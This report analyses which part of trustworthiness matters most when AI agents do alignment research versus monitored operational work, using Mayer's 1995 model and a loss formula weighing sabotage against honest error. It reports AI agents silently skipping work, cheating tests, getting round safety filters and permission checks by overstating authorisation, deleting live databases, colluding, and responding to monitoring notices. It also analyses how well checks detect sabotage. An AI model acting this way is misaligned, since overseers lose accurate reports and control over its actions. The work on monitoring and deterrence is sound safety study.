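# Which component of trustworthiness matters most when AI is given alignment research or operational tasks

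## What are the components of trustworthiness, and what are the two kinds of work?

Trustworthiness is what makes a person, institution or machine worth relying on. Researchers who study organisations often split it into competence (whether the other party can do the job), integrity (whether it reports honestly and keeps to agreed rules) and benevolence (whether it wants the good of the people it works for). The split now matters in practice to companies that give work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Some of that work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some is operational, meaning routine work with a defined goal, such as deploying software or processing claims. People can usually observe the results of operational work soon afterwards.

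Intuitively, honesty and good intentions seem to matter most in alignment research, and skill seems to matter most in operational tasks. Whether that is right depends on what each quality means in an AI system and how it fails.

### Two examples

Suppose a company wants to release a more capable successor to its current AI model. It first needs a safety assessment, an overall judgement, drawn from many pieces of research, of how likely the successor is to be dangerously misaligned. Copies of the current model do much of that research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes such a programme as a chain. Agent N works with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability looks high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess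 Agent N+2. Early on, people choose the research directions and put the assessment together themselves. Later, the agents put it together, and the humans' role is roughly that of a funding body reading the results of a grant.

AI already does some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that devise and run training to remove faults such as deception from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and its alignment chapter includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment".

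In the other, more routine example, an agent deploys changes to a company's billing software. Automated tests run before each release, a log records every command, and the engineers roll the software back to the previous version if errors jump after a release.

The two cases differ most in verification cost, the time, skill and money needed to find out whether work is right. The billing company needs almost none of these to learn that a test has failed. The company with the new model cannot let it do serious harm to see what happens, so, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, its researchers measure stand-ins such as honesty tests and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it has no such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is fairly crisp, while deciding what the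 experiment implies about a model nobody has yet deployed is fuzzy.

The cases may also differ in detection rate, the share of faults that checking catches. The rate may not be the same for honest errors and deliberate faults, because an honest error could be anywhere in the billing code, while an AI can put a deliberate fault in a part that no test covers.

### The 1995 model

The three-part division comes from management theory. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier theories, some with a single factor and one with ten, and argued that three factors account for most of trustworthiness. They defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other.

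That last condition matters here because a company that can check everything and undo anything is hardly vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues list monitoring as an example of declining to take a risk on someone. They also distinguish being willing to rely on someone from actually doing so, since a person can be willing to rely on a colleague and never have occasion to. With AI systems, the act is deference, which means acting on a system's work or decisions without checking them well enough to catch serious faults. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* mostly uses the word for handing AIs virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the risks, but it also allows for deference on individual tasks. A company that accepts an assessment it cannot evaluate is deferring on that task, whatever it does on other tasks.

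Ability, the first of the three factors, is specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a technical expert whom a firm would trust with analysis but not with a call to an important customer, and they insist that "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Benevolence is the extent to which people believe that the other party wants to do them good, aside from any selfish profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged to or rewarded for it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because someone who pursues profit at all costs is also following a principle.

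Mayer and colleagues say that each factor "may vary independently of the others", meaning that the factors are separable rather than unrelated. A skilled mentor known to be honest may have no attachment to the protégé, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A devoted mentor with poor judgement could wreck the protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues did not settle which factor is most critical in which situation, but said the question deserved investigation.

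This model may not apply to software, because it describes one person trusting another inside an organisation, and Mayer and colleagues warned that it might not generalise. They restricted trust to parties whom people perceive as acting with volition, so a farmer who takes a risk on the weather does not trust it in their sense. Their three factors are also *perceived* qualities, which explain when people trust, not when they should. An agent that writes convincing reports could be rated highly on all three without being trustworthy.

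AI researchers still use the model. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares a language model's internal representation of "trust" with the concepts in five theories, and lists the 1995 model as the only one of the five to cover all three factors. There is also some evidence that greater ability does not necessarily bring greater integrity in machines. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), a user's expectations were more likely to skew the analysis of the more capable language models.

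### What the components look like in an AI system

None of this requires deciding whether AI systems have feelings. Ability, usually called competence in work on AI, shows in the quality of finished work. It includes sound judgement and knowing the limits of one's own results. An agent shows integrity when its report matches the log of its actions and when it keeps to the rules even if it has reason to conclude that nobody is checking.

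Benevolence is harder to define for an AI, because it involves wanting to do good, and whether an AI wants anything is disputed. A workable substitute is whether the agent acts for the good of the people it works for when no instruction or reward calls for it, for instance by pointing out a flaw that nobody asked about. This is weaker than what Mayer and colleagues had in mind. Training could produce the outward signs of concern and little else, and an agent trained that way could still meet the definition.

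Reliability is a separate component from competence, though the two are easy to confuse. It is how consistently a system performs at the level it is capable of, across repeated runs and changed conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure one part of reliability by running each task several times and scoring the agent (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, because the score deliberately leaves out skill. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

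The four dimensions in their full account are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Here, "reliability" means consistency and robustness. They define predictability as whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. That fits better under competence, because it is a matter of knowing one's limits. Safety covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the damage is, so it overlaps with integrity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for systems that act on the outside world. In the billing example, the rollback system provides much of the recoverability, regardless of the agent's own qualities.

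In their 1995 model, Mayer and colleagues count the consistency of a person's past actions among the signs of integrity, and say that a lack of reliability would damage integrity. They also say that consistency is not enough. A person can be consistently selfish, and a boss who always punishes people for reporting bad news is so predictable that nobody reports any. An AI agent's output varies from run to run, partly by chance. If an agent deploys correctly on Monday and botches the same job on Tuesday, that is a reliability problem, but reporting the botched job as a success is an integrity problem, even if the agent does so every time.

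### How each component fails

In the safety assessment, an agent could fail through incompetence by combining evidence badly. For example, five experiments might each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model (the figures are invented). If the experiments are independent, all five will miss it about once in 100,000 cases. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance that all five miss it may be close to 10 per cent. An agent that wrongly treats them as independent will honestly report that the model is very safe. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an assessment can go catastrophically wrong in this way even when none of its experiments is faulty.

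Operational failures of competence are easier to find. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a company's live database for a test copy and destroyed it. The model admitted its mistake, so it met the reporting side of integrity. Backups restored only part of the data, which shows that the ability to undo an action depends on the backups. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a similar mistake involving junctions, a type of link between folders.

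Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) comes closest to a field report on integrity in research. It describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so, though it would typically admit this at once when asked outright whether it had followed the full instructions. A safety assessment built this way might list twelve experiments when the agents had properly run nine. A related fault is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving the task's purpose. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when the coding task was impossible.

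The Redwood Research author doubts that the overselling is intentional sabotage, which means deliberately making work worse or misleading while appearing to do it properly. Sandbagging, which is closely related, means deliberately withholding ability or effort. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models with the threat of sabotage in mind, specifically by an AI research assistant that undermines safety research inside the leading company where it works. Careless overselling and sabotage are both failures of integrity, but a saboteur would be trying to get past the reviewers.

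The motives behind operational breaches of integrity can be quite mild. While monitoring its own internal use, Anthropic caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subordinate agents with the permission checks turned off. The cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Getting round a broken check shows competence, if anything. Some incidents are harder to classify. Rabanser and colleagues cite the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They treat this as unreliability, though it could equally be called breaking a rule.

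Failures of benevolence leave less evidence, so these examples are invented. In the safety assessment, an agent runs every test on its list and reports each result truthfully. Its working notes also record signs of a dangerous behaviour that none of the tests covers, but nobody asked about it and the agent leaves it out of the report. At the billing company, the agent's notes record that an error in the specification will cause some customers to be charged twice from next month. The tests do not cover the error, the instructions are to deploy, and the agent deploys. If the notes held no sign of the problem, each case would be a failure of competence instead.

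### The view and its three questions

This report examines the view that hard-to-check research, such as much alignment research, depends mainly on integrity and benevolence, while monitored operational work depends mainly on competence and reliability. The reasoning is that tests, logs and rollback limit what a dishonest agent can get away with, so the main concern is whether it can do the job. Without those checks, the company has to rely on what the agent tells it.

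How much alignment research fits that description is debatable. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that much of it resembles normal science, which people evaluate fairly well, and that the more conceptual part is the worry. For that part, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* how humans would come to trust an AI to report "honest good" alignment arguments if they cannot tell good ones from bad ones. Both qualities are needed, since an honest agent with bad arguments would not help.

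Others also include skill in their requirements for automated safety research. In *Bruce W Lee's Shortform*, Lee puts the absence of scheming first and good enough goals second, but he also asks for competence at the specific task, even for narrow jobs such as auditing code for sabotage. Redwood Research wants AIs that don't scheme, that faithfully pursue people's interests on work nobody can check, and that have the wisdom to do such work well.

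Some of the disagreement arises because "depends mainly on" can refer to different questions. One is whether integrity (or benevolence) matters more in research than in operations. Another is which failing causes the most harm within each kind of work. These can have different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dishonesty causes 30 per cent of the harm from bad safety assessments and honest error 70 per cent, while for bad deployments the split is 5 and 95. Dishonesty then causes six times the share of harm in research that it does in operations, but honest error still causes most of the harm in both. The real shares depend on how good the checking is, how much room there is for sabotage, and whether the probability of a disposition to sabotage is above or below the break-even point, where expected losses from sabotage equal those from honest error.

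The remaining question is which component is hardest to establish before handing over the work. A component can be very hard to establish even if its absence causes little of the harm, and vice versa. Mayer and colleagues noted that strong controls can hinder trust, because people may attribute good conduct to the controls. The same problem applies to AI. A thousand clean deployments under full logging are good evidence that the billing agent is competent and reliable, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with the logging off.

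## How do checking and opportunities for sabotage change the weights?

People who compare dishonesty with incompetence can easily muddle how often faults occur, how many get past the checks and how much harm each one does. A simple formula keeps these apart. If a company gives an AI agent a batch of work, its expected loss is roughly:

*N* · *e* · (1 − *d*ₑ) · *L*ₑ + *m* · *A* · (1 − *d*ₛ) · *L*ₛ + *C*

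The agent does *N* tasks and makes an honest error in a share *e* of them. Checking catches a share *d*ₑ of those errors, and each missed error causes a loss of *L*ₑ. The error loss is the number of missed errors times *L*ₑ. For the sabotage loss, *m* is the probability that the agent is disposed to sabotage. Such an agent would make *A* attempts, checking would catch a share *d*ₛ of them, and each missed attempt would cause a loss of *L*ₛ. *C* is the cost of checking.

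Competence and reliability both enter the formula through *e*. The probability *m* combines integrity and benevolence, since a saboteur has neither, so the formula cannot show which matters more. It also does not account well for an agent that carelessly oversells its work or one that quietly withholds effort.

There are two detection rates because the same check can be good at finding mistakes and bad at finding deceit. Financial auditors face this problem too. *ISA (UK) 240* (2021), a standard from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), distinguishes misstatements due to fraud from those due to error. In an earlier version, the FRC told auditors that the risk of missing fraud is higher than the risk of missing error, because fraudsters may forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor. Where people collude, false evidence can look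 persuasive. The FRC later changed "is higher" to "may be higher". The softer wording seems right for AI too, since a clumsy saboteur could be easier to catch than an obscure bug.

### Two worked cases

The figures below are invented, with losses in arbitrary units. Real error rates have to come from measurement.

| | Operations | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (*N*) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Error rate (*e*) | 2% | 20% |
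| Share of errors caught (*d*ₑ) | 95% | 30% |
| Loss per missed error (*L*ₑ) | 10 | 50 |
| Attempts by a saboteur (*A*) | 1 | 10 |
| Share of sabotage caught (*d*ₛ) | 90% | 20% |
| Loss per missed sabotage (*L*ₛ) | 500 | 500 |
| **Error loss** | 10 | 140 |
| **Sabotage loss** | 50*m* | 4,000*m* |
| **Break-even *m*** | 20% | 3.5% |

In operations, the billing agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. The checks miss one of them, which causes a loss of 10. A saboteur would make one attempt with a 10 per cent chance of getting through, so the expected loss from sabotage is 50 times *m*, the probability that the agent is a saboteur. Sabotage becomes the larger worry only if the company thinks *m* is above 20 per cent.

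In research, the agent gets four out of 20 pieces of work wrong. The checks miss 2.8 of these on average, for a loss of 140. A saboteur would get eight out of ten attempts past the checks. Sabotage becomes the larger worry once *m* passes 3.5 per cent.

Suppose the company puts *m* at 1 per cent for both agents. The expected harm from sabotage is then 40 in research, 80 times the 0.5 in operations. Honest error still does more harm in both, at 140 in research and 10 in operations. If *m* is 5 per cent, the harm from sabotage rises to 200 in research, overtaking honest error there, but to only 2.5 in operations. We therefore can't tell from facts about research alone whether it "depends mainly on" integrity and benevolence; we also need to know how likely the agent is to be a saboteur.

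As people usually assume, honesty matters more in research, where work is harder to check, but competence matters more there too. Halving the error rate would save 5 in operations and 70 in research.

The gap between the two break-even points has a less obvious source. Dividing the error loss by the sabotage loss per saboteur gives the break-even probability:

*m*\* = [*N* · *e* · *L*ₑ · (1 − *d*ₑ)] / [*A* · *L*ₛ · (1 − *d*ₛ)]

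Detection affects the break-even point only through the ratio of the two miss rates. With no checking at all, the loss from honest error would be 200 in both cases, and the break-even point would be 40 per cent in operations and 4 per cent in research. That tenfold gap comes entirely from *A*, the number of attempts. If a saboteur made one attempt in research instead of ten, the break-even point with the original checks would be 35 per cent, higher than in operations. Anyone who thinks research depends mainly on integrity therefore needs a reason to expect more sabotage attempts there. Low detection could be that reason if it emboldens the saboteur, but the argument would then depend on deterrence.

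### What better checking does

Suppose the company improves its checks on research.

| Research case | Errors caught | Sabotage caught | Attempts | Error loss | Sabotage loss | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 20% | 10 | 140 | 4,000*m* | 3.5% |
| Better at errors only | 80% | 20% | 10 | 40 | 4,000*m* | 1% |
| Better at both | 80% | 80% | 10 | 40 | 1,000*m* | 4% |
| Better at both, with deterrence | 80% | 80% | 2 | 40 | 200*m* | 20% |

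If checks catch 80 per cent of errors but no more sabotage than before, the break-even point falls to 1 per cent. Automatically rerunning every experiment might have this effect, if a saboteur could choose faults that a rerun would reproduce. For an agent with an *m* of 2 per cent, the loss from honest error falls from 140 to 40 while the loss from sabotage stays at 80, so sabotage becomes the main worry. The company is better off than before, but integrity accounts for a larger share of the remaining loss.

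If the checks catch 80 per cent of both kinds of fault, the break-even point moves only from 3.5 to 4 per cent, because the two miss rates have fallen by similar factors. At an *m* of 2 per cent, the combined loss drops from 220 to 60, but the share from each kind of fault stays much the same. Every component therefore matters more when checking takes more effort. Their relative importance changes when the checks are not equally effective against errors and sabotage, or when they change what a saboteur attempts.

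How much the company should spend on checking also depends on *m*. Replacing the original checks with the ones that catch 80 per cent of everything saves 100 in errors plus 3,000*m* in sabotage, even if the new checks deter no one. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to 130 for them if *m* is 1 per cent and up to 250 if it is 5 per cent.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI and chooses how hard to check it for honest mistakes. The model has no saboteur. One of its formulas for the share of errors caught is 1 − exp(−α*s*), where *s* is effort and α is the worker's skill at checking. On that curve, catching 80 per cent of errors takes about four and a half times as much effort as catching 30 per cent, and catching 95 per cent takes more than eight times as much. The paper also assumes that each extra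 unit of effort is a greater burden than the last. A company that planned its checking with this model would value the better checks at 100 and leave out the 3,000*m*.

### Deterrence

Monitoring can deter deliberate sabotage, but it won't stop an agent from misunderstanding a specification unless the prospect of review makes the agent more careful. In the last row of the table, better checks are assumed to cut the number of attempts from ten to two, which gives the research case the same break-even point as operations. That assumption changes the result more than anything else in the table, so it needs support.

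The economic argument for it goes back to Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. The number of offences then falls as either the probability of conviction or the punishment rises. Becker looked for the policy that minimizes the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. That policy usually leaves some offences undetected, because near-certain conviction costs too much.

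Becker's offenders, unlike the saboteur in the formula above, need not have unusual motives. They offend because their costs and benefits differ from other people's. On this account there would be no separate *m*, only a number of offences that depends on incentives and on what Becker called the willingness to commit an illegal act. Becker also observed that a state can save on police by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, but it is unclear what harsh punishment would mean for an AI agent. A company can retrain, restrict or withdraw the agent, but whether any of these would deter it depends on what it is pursuing. If they would not, the risk of being caught would do little to discourage sabotage.

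Game theorists use inspection games to study how much detection is needed to deter violations. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping to the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers a state that gains *g* from an undetected violation of an arms treaty and loses *b* if inspectors detect it. With no false alarms, the state will comply if the chance of escaping detection is below *b*/(*b* + *g*). If checks miss 80 per cent of sabotage, as in the original research case, the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter it, but just over a quarter of the gain is enough if they miss 20 per cent. Deterrence in this model is all or nothing, so a fall from ten attempts to two would need another cause, such as some opportunities being more tempting than others.

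Inspectors respond to incentives as well. In another of Avenhaus's examples, inspectors check tickets on Munich's public transport. If everyone paid, inspection would waste money, but if it stopped, nobody would pay. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check cost 2 and the fine were 40 (invented figures), 5 per cent would dodge, whatever the fare.

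Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern when they apply Becker's reasoning to a pair of AI systems, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. At the equilibrium of their basic game, a harsher penalty for the solver lowers the rate of auditing but does not change the share of bad answers. They also show that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium. To address this, they keep adjusting both systems' rewards throughout training, which cut hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52 per cent in a small language model. "Incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more or less likely; the system need not reason about penalties.

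A company with a long run of clean audits will be tempted to save money on the next one. It can resist this by committing publicly to a level of inspection beforehand. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this "leadership", and Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, showed that when an inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Audits would therefore stop deterring an agent that could work out that there were none left that year.

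Checks can deter without being thorough. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a simulation with an audit intensity of 0.3, in which each audit verified a limited number of the claims in an AI agent's report. Bad approvals stayed at or below 1.2 per cent even when the auditor verified very few claims. If this result held outside the simulation, a company could deter false claims throughout a report by checking only a sample of them.

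### Do AI agents respond to monitoring?

Some models cheat less when told they are being monitored, though perhaps not out of fear. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 programming tasks, each with one test that required a wrong answer, so the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 22. When Ghosh added a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, it cheated on 8. With the sentence "This session is recorded", it cheated on 6. Its success on ordinary tasks barely changed under any of the notices (28 or 29 out of 30). This suggests that monitoring affects the model's choices but not its skill, although 30 tasks would reveal only a large difference.

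But a plain instruction not to special-case the tests, with no mention of an observer, cut the cheating to 1. Ghosh also gave the model an extra tool that he falsely said was unrecorded. If the model had been avoiding detection, it should have started cheating through that tool, but it never did. The notices may therefore have worked mainly by reminding the model of a norm, which would do little to stop an agent with a hidden objective. The experiments come from a small company that makes the logging tool they used, and they concern reward hacking, not sabotage. If *A* did fall from 10 to about 3.6, in the same proportion as cheating fell under the AI-reviewer notice, the break-even point in the last row of the table would be 11 per cent instead of 20.

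Other experiments are less encouraging. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents into 420 teams, forbade them to discuss their tasks, and told half the teams that a human auditor was reviewing the chat. Agents who knew about the auditor broke the rule about twice as often (6.3 per cent against 3.2). Most of the rule-breaking posts pointed out a faulty test, so some agents may have been trying to report it to the auditor. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents about monitoring reduced collusion only marginally, and in one condition collusion increased significantly.

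Weak enforcement can also be worse than none. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the instructions didn't mention a penalty. Its compliance fell to 34 per cent when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100 per cent when an audit was likely and the fine was larger. Gemini seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, complied every time under the same small fine.

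Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found a similar split in a game where an agent could pay to uncover a hazard facing another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when paying would leave it slightly worse off in the game, and always paid when it would leave it slightly better off. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but paid in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where paying left it worse off. A company that relies on penalties needs to know whether its agent responds to such incentives.

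Besides deterring attempts, checks can stop them from succeeding. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of agents based on the model Grok. When the town punished crimes after the fact, the main offender kept committing them. In one study it received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. When a rule blocked harmful actions before they took effect, there were no crimes in any run. The contrast between punishing and blocking is hard to dismiss, although the prompt had pushed the offender into its role and two of the three researchers had designed the protocol behind the rule.

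Blocking actions suits operational tasks. A billing agent without permission to delete customer records cannot delete them, even if it tries. There is less to block in research, where an agent may do damage by how it interprets a result. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their rules, which can block a forbidden action but cannot detect whether a permitted message is misleading.

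### When competence raises the expected loss

A more skilled honest agent makes fewer errors, so the loss is smaller. Skill also helps a saboteur find openings, which raises *A* in the formula, choose damaging targets, which raises *L*ₛ, and hide the result, which lowers *d*ₛ.

If the company in the original research case used a more capable agent, with an error rate of 10 per cent instead of 20, it would save 70. If that agent were a saboteur that made 15 attempts instead of ten, and reviewers caught 10 per cent of them instead of 20, the sabotage loss would be 6,750*m* instead of 4,000*m*. The more capable agent is therefore the better choice only if *m* is below about 2.5 per cent, because above that the extra sabotage loss is greater than the 70 saved.

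Greater competence also changes the weights, even if the agent gets no better at sabotage. If the error rate in research fell to 5 per cent and nothing else changed, the error loss would be 35 and the break-even point would be 0.9 per cent. As agents make fewer errors, sabotage becomes a larger share of the remaining risk, even if they are no less honest.

In the model from Huang and colleagues, a rational worker also checks a better AI less, because the benefit of verification is proportional to the AI's error rate. They show that better AI can lead some workers to delegate too much and produce worse results, even without sabotage. Sabotage would add to the danger. Suppose the billing agent's error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the company drops its manual reviews. The remaining checks catch 80 per cent of errors and 40 per cent of sabotage. The error loss is still 10,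 so the company's records of billing mistakes look the same as before. But the sabotage loss has risen from 50*m* to 300*m*. The break-even point has therefore dropped from 20 per cent to 3.3 per cent, about where research started, and a disposition to sabotage that hardly mattered before now matters a good deal.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The formula adds losses together, which may be wrong for sabotage. If all ten attempts in the research case serve to get one dangerous model approved, the eight that get through do the same damage once. The sabotage loss is then about 500*m* instead of 4,000*m*, and the break-even point rises to 28 per cent. Better detection also helps less than it seems to, because even with 80 per cent detection, an agent that keeps trying has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Losses from honest errors do not simply add up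 either, particularly when several results share the same error. Honest errors can also make sabotage harder to spot, because a reviewer who sees many innocent bugs has less reason to suspect the next one.

Whether the agent could keep trying is a separate assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects eight of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three. Repeated attempts likewise make a saboteur more likely to be caught. If each attempt in the original research case has an independent 20 per cent chance of being detected, and the company removes the agent after the first catch, an average of 3.6 attempts succeed, compared with eight if the agent can keep trying. The break-even point rises to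 7.8 per cent. With the checks that catch 80 per cent of everything, it rises to 32 per cent, even without deterrence.

That result depends on reviewers recognising sabotage when they find it. A deliberate flaw in an analysis can look like an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer who simply corrects it leaves the saboteur free to try again. The result also assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. A saboteur that uses the same trick every time might fail at the first attempt if reviewers know the trick, and succeed all ten times if they do not. With a 20 per cent chance that reviewers know the trick, an average of eight attempts again get through.

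The probability *m* is not fixed. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 78 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated when a scripted teammate stayed silent, 98 per cent when it admitted to cheating, and 45 per cent when it described reporting the problem honestly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in that experiment, although it cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's 60 tasks. The tasks and instructions differed, and a figure for *m* from one setting may likewise not carry over to another. Cheating on a test is much milder than sabotage, so none of these percentages is an estimate of *m*.

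Reading *m* as a frequency creates another problem. A company that employs 100 people, each with a 3 per cent chance of being dishonest, should expect about three dishonest employees. If a disposition to sabotage comes from training, a company that runs 100 copies of one AI model may have either no saboteurs or 100. The expected loss is the same, but the worst case is far worse for the company running the copies. If it could not survive that loss, it should give integrity and benevolence more weight than the break-even point suggests.

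The detection rates are probably the weakest inputs. A company can estimate *d*ₑ by planting known bugs and counting how many its reviewers find. Estimating *d*ₛ is harder because someone has to play the saboteur, and a real one may be more inventive. Sabotage that nobody catches also leaves no record to correct the estimate. Avenhaus mentions that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, so the inspections caught fewer of them than random checks would have. If the billing company's checks catch 50 per cent of sabotage rather than the 90 per cent it assumes, its break-even point falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, and its routine, well-monitored operations depend on integrity almost as much as the research does.

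## Which component matters most when people delegate to people?

Companies have only recently begun to hand work to AI agents, but people have long relied on mechanics, doctors and scientists whose work they could not fully check. Some researchers study this reliance by asking people whom they trust and why, while others observe what experts do when they could cheat. The two approaches can give different answers, because the qualities that make people willing to rely on someone may not be the ones that make that person safe to rely on.

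### What makes people trust a colleague

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined results from 132 samples of working adults. It sorted the survey measures into ability, benevolence and integrity, following the 1995 model. After correction for measurement error, trust correlated about equally with ability (0.67), benevolence (0.63) and integrity (0.62).

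Those figures overlap considerably because people who think a colleague is honest usually think the colleague is kind and skilled too. Colquitt and colleagues therefore estimated the weight of each component with the others held constant. If two colleagues seem equally kind and honest, but one seems more capable by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), people trust the more capable one more by 0.39 of a standard deviation. The equivalent weight is 0.26 for benevolence and 0.15 for integrity.

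So ability comes first, but the low figure for integrity should be read cautiously. Colquitt and colleagues warn that statistical weights become unstable when the components overlap this much. Their integrity category also included reliability and consistency, which this report treats as a separate component. When they looked at what people did, such as delegating an important task or choosing not to monitor someone, ability and integrity tied at 0.38, with benevolence at 0.32. Those choices are closer to deference than a feeling of trust is.

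Thirty of the 35 samples on integrity measured trust in leaders, and in those the corrected correlation between integrity and trust was 0.67. In the four samples about coworkers it was 0.13, though the results varied widely. Employees have reason to care whether their boss is fair. A company that gives work to an AI agent is in the boss's position, and the surveys provide much less evidence about what makes bosses trust the people who work for them.

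Colquitt and colleagues also compared types of work, which is directly relevant to the view that operations and research need different components of trustworthiness. The table gives each component's uncorrected correlation with trust and the number of samples it is based on.

| Type of job | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.64 (2) | 0.62 (3) | 0.30 (7) |
| Service | 0.56 (1) | 0.46 (3) | 0.62 (5) |
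| Managerial | 0.41 (3) | 0.29 (2) | 0.65 (2) |

If managerial work is harder to check than manufacturing, the columns for ability and integrity largely fit the view. Benevolence shows the opposite pattern, because its link to trust is strongest in manufacturing. Most of the figures rest on two or three samples, too few for firm conclusions. Colquitt and colleagues also suggest that integrity matters more where one person has authority over another, which would explain the managerial result even if difficulty of checking played no part.

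None of these figures measures whether the trust was deserved. Even the job performance results measure how well the person who trusts performs, not whether their colleagues did what they were trusted to do. People who trust their colleagues tend to perform better themselves, perhaps because they spend less effort watching others.

### Firefighters and other risky operations

Firefighting is operational work in the sense used here, since it has a defined goal and everyone soon sees the result. *Trust in Typical and High-Reliability Contexts* (Colquitt, LePine and colleagues, 2011) compared firefighters' trust in one another during dangerous, unpredictable tasks and during ordinary ones. In the dangerous tasks, firefighters based their trust on coworkers' integrity. In the ordinary tasks, they also based it on benevolence and on identification, a sense of having something in common with the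 other person.

This counts to some extent against the claim that operations need mainly competence. It suggests that integrity can matter a great deal even when results are easy to see, although the contrast was between integrity and two warmer qualities, so it does not show that firefighters value integrity more than competence. A crew quickly finds out that someone has left their post but can do nothing to reverse it, whereas the billing company from the earlier example can restore the previous version of its software. The case for putting competence first is therefore stronger for operations where failures are reversible as well as visible.

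Firefighters also have little evidence of how their colleagues perform at fires. Pratt, Lepisto and Dane (2019) note in *The Hidden Side of Trust* that only about 4 per cent of calls to US fire stations involve fires. The firefighters they interviewed described sorting colleagues into types based on how they behaved around the station, including how they prepared meals. They trusted the "workers", who were committed to the job. They generally distrusted those who were there for the pay and those who were "book smart", so knowledge alone did not earn trust. They rarely changed these labels after seeing a colleague at a real fire.

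The labels may be partly right, since a survey by Pratt and colleagues suggested that "workers" were more likely to volunteer for extra training. But volunteering for training is not evidence of what they do at a fire. A firefighter who cooks well and talks well about the job could be trusted for years before anyone finds out how they perform there.

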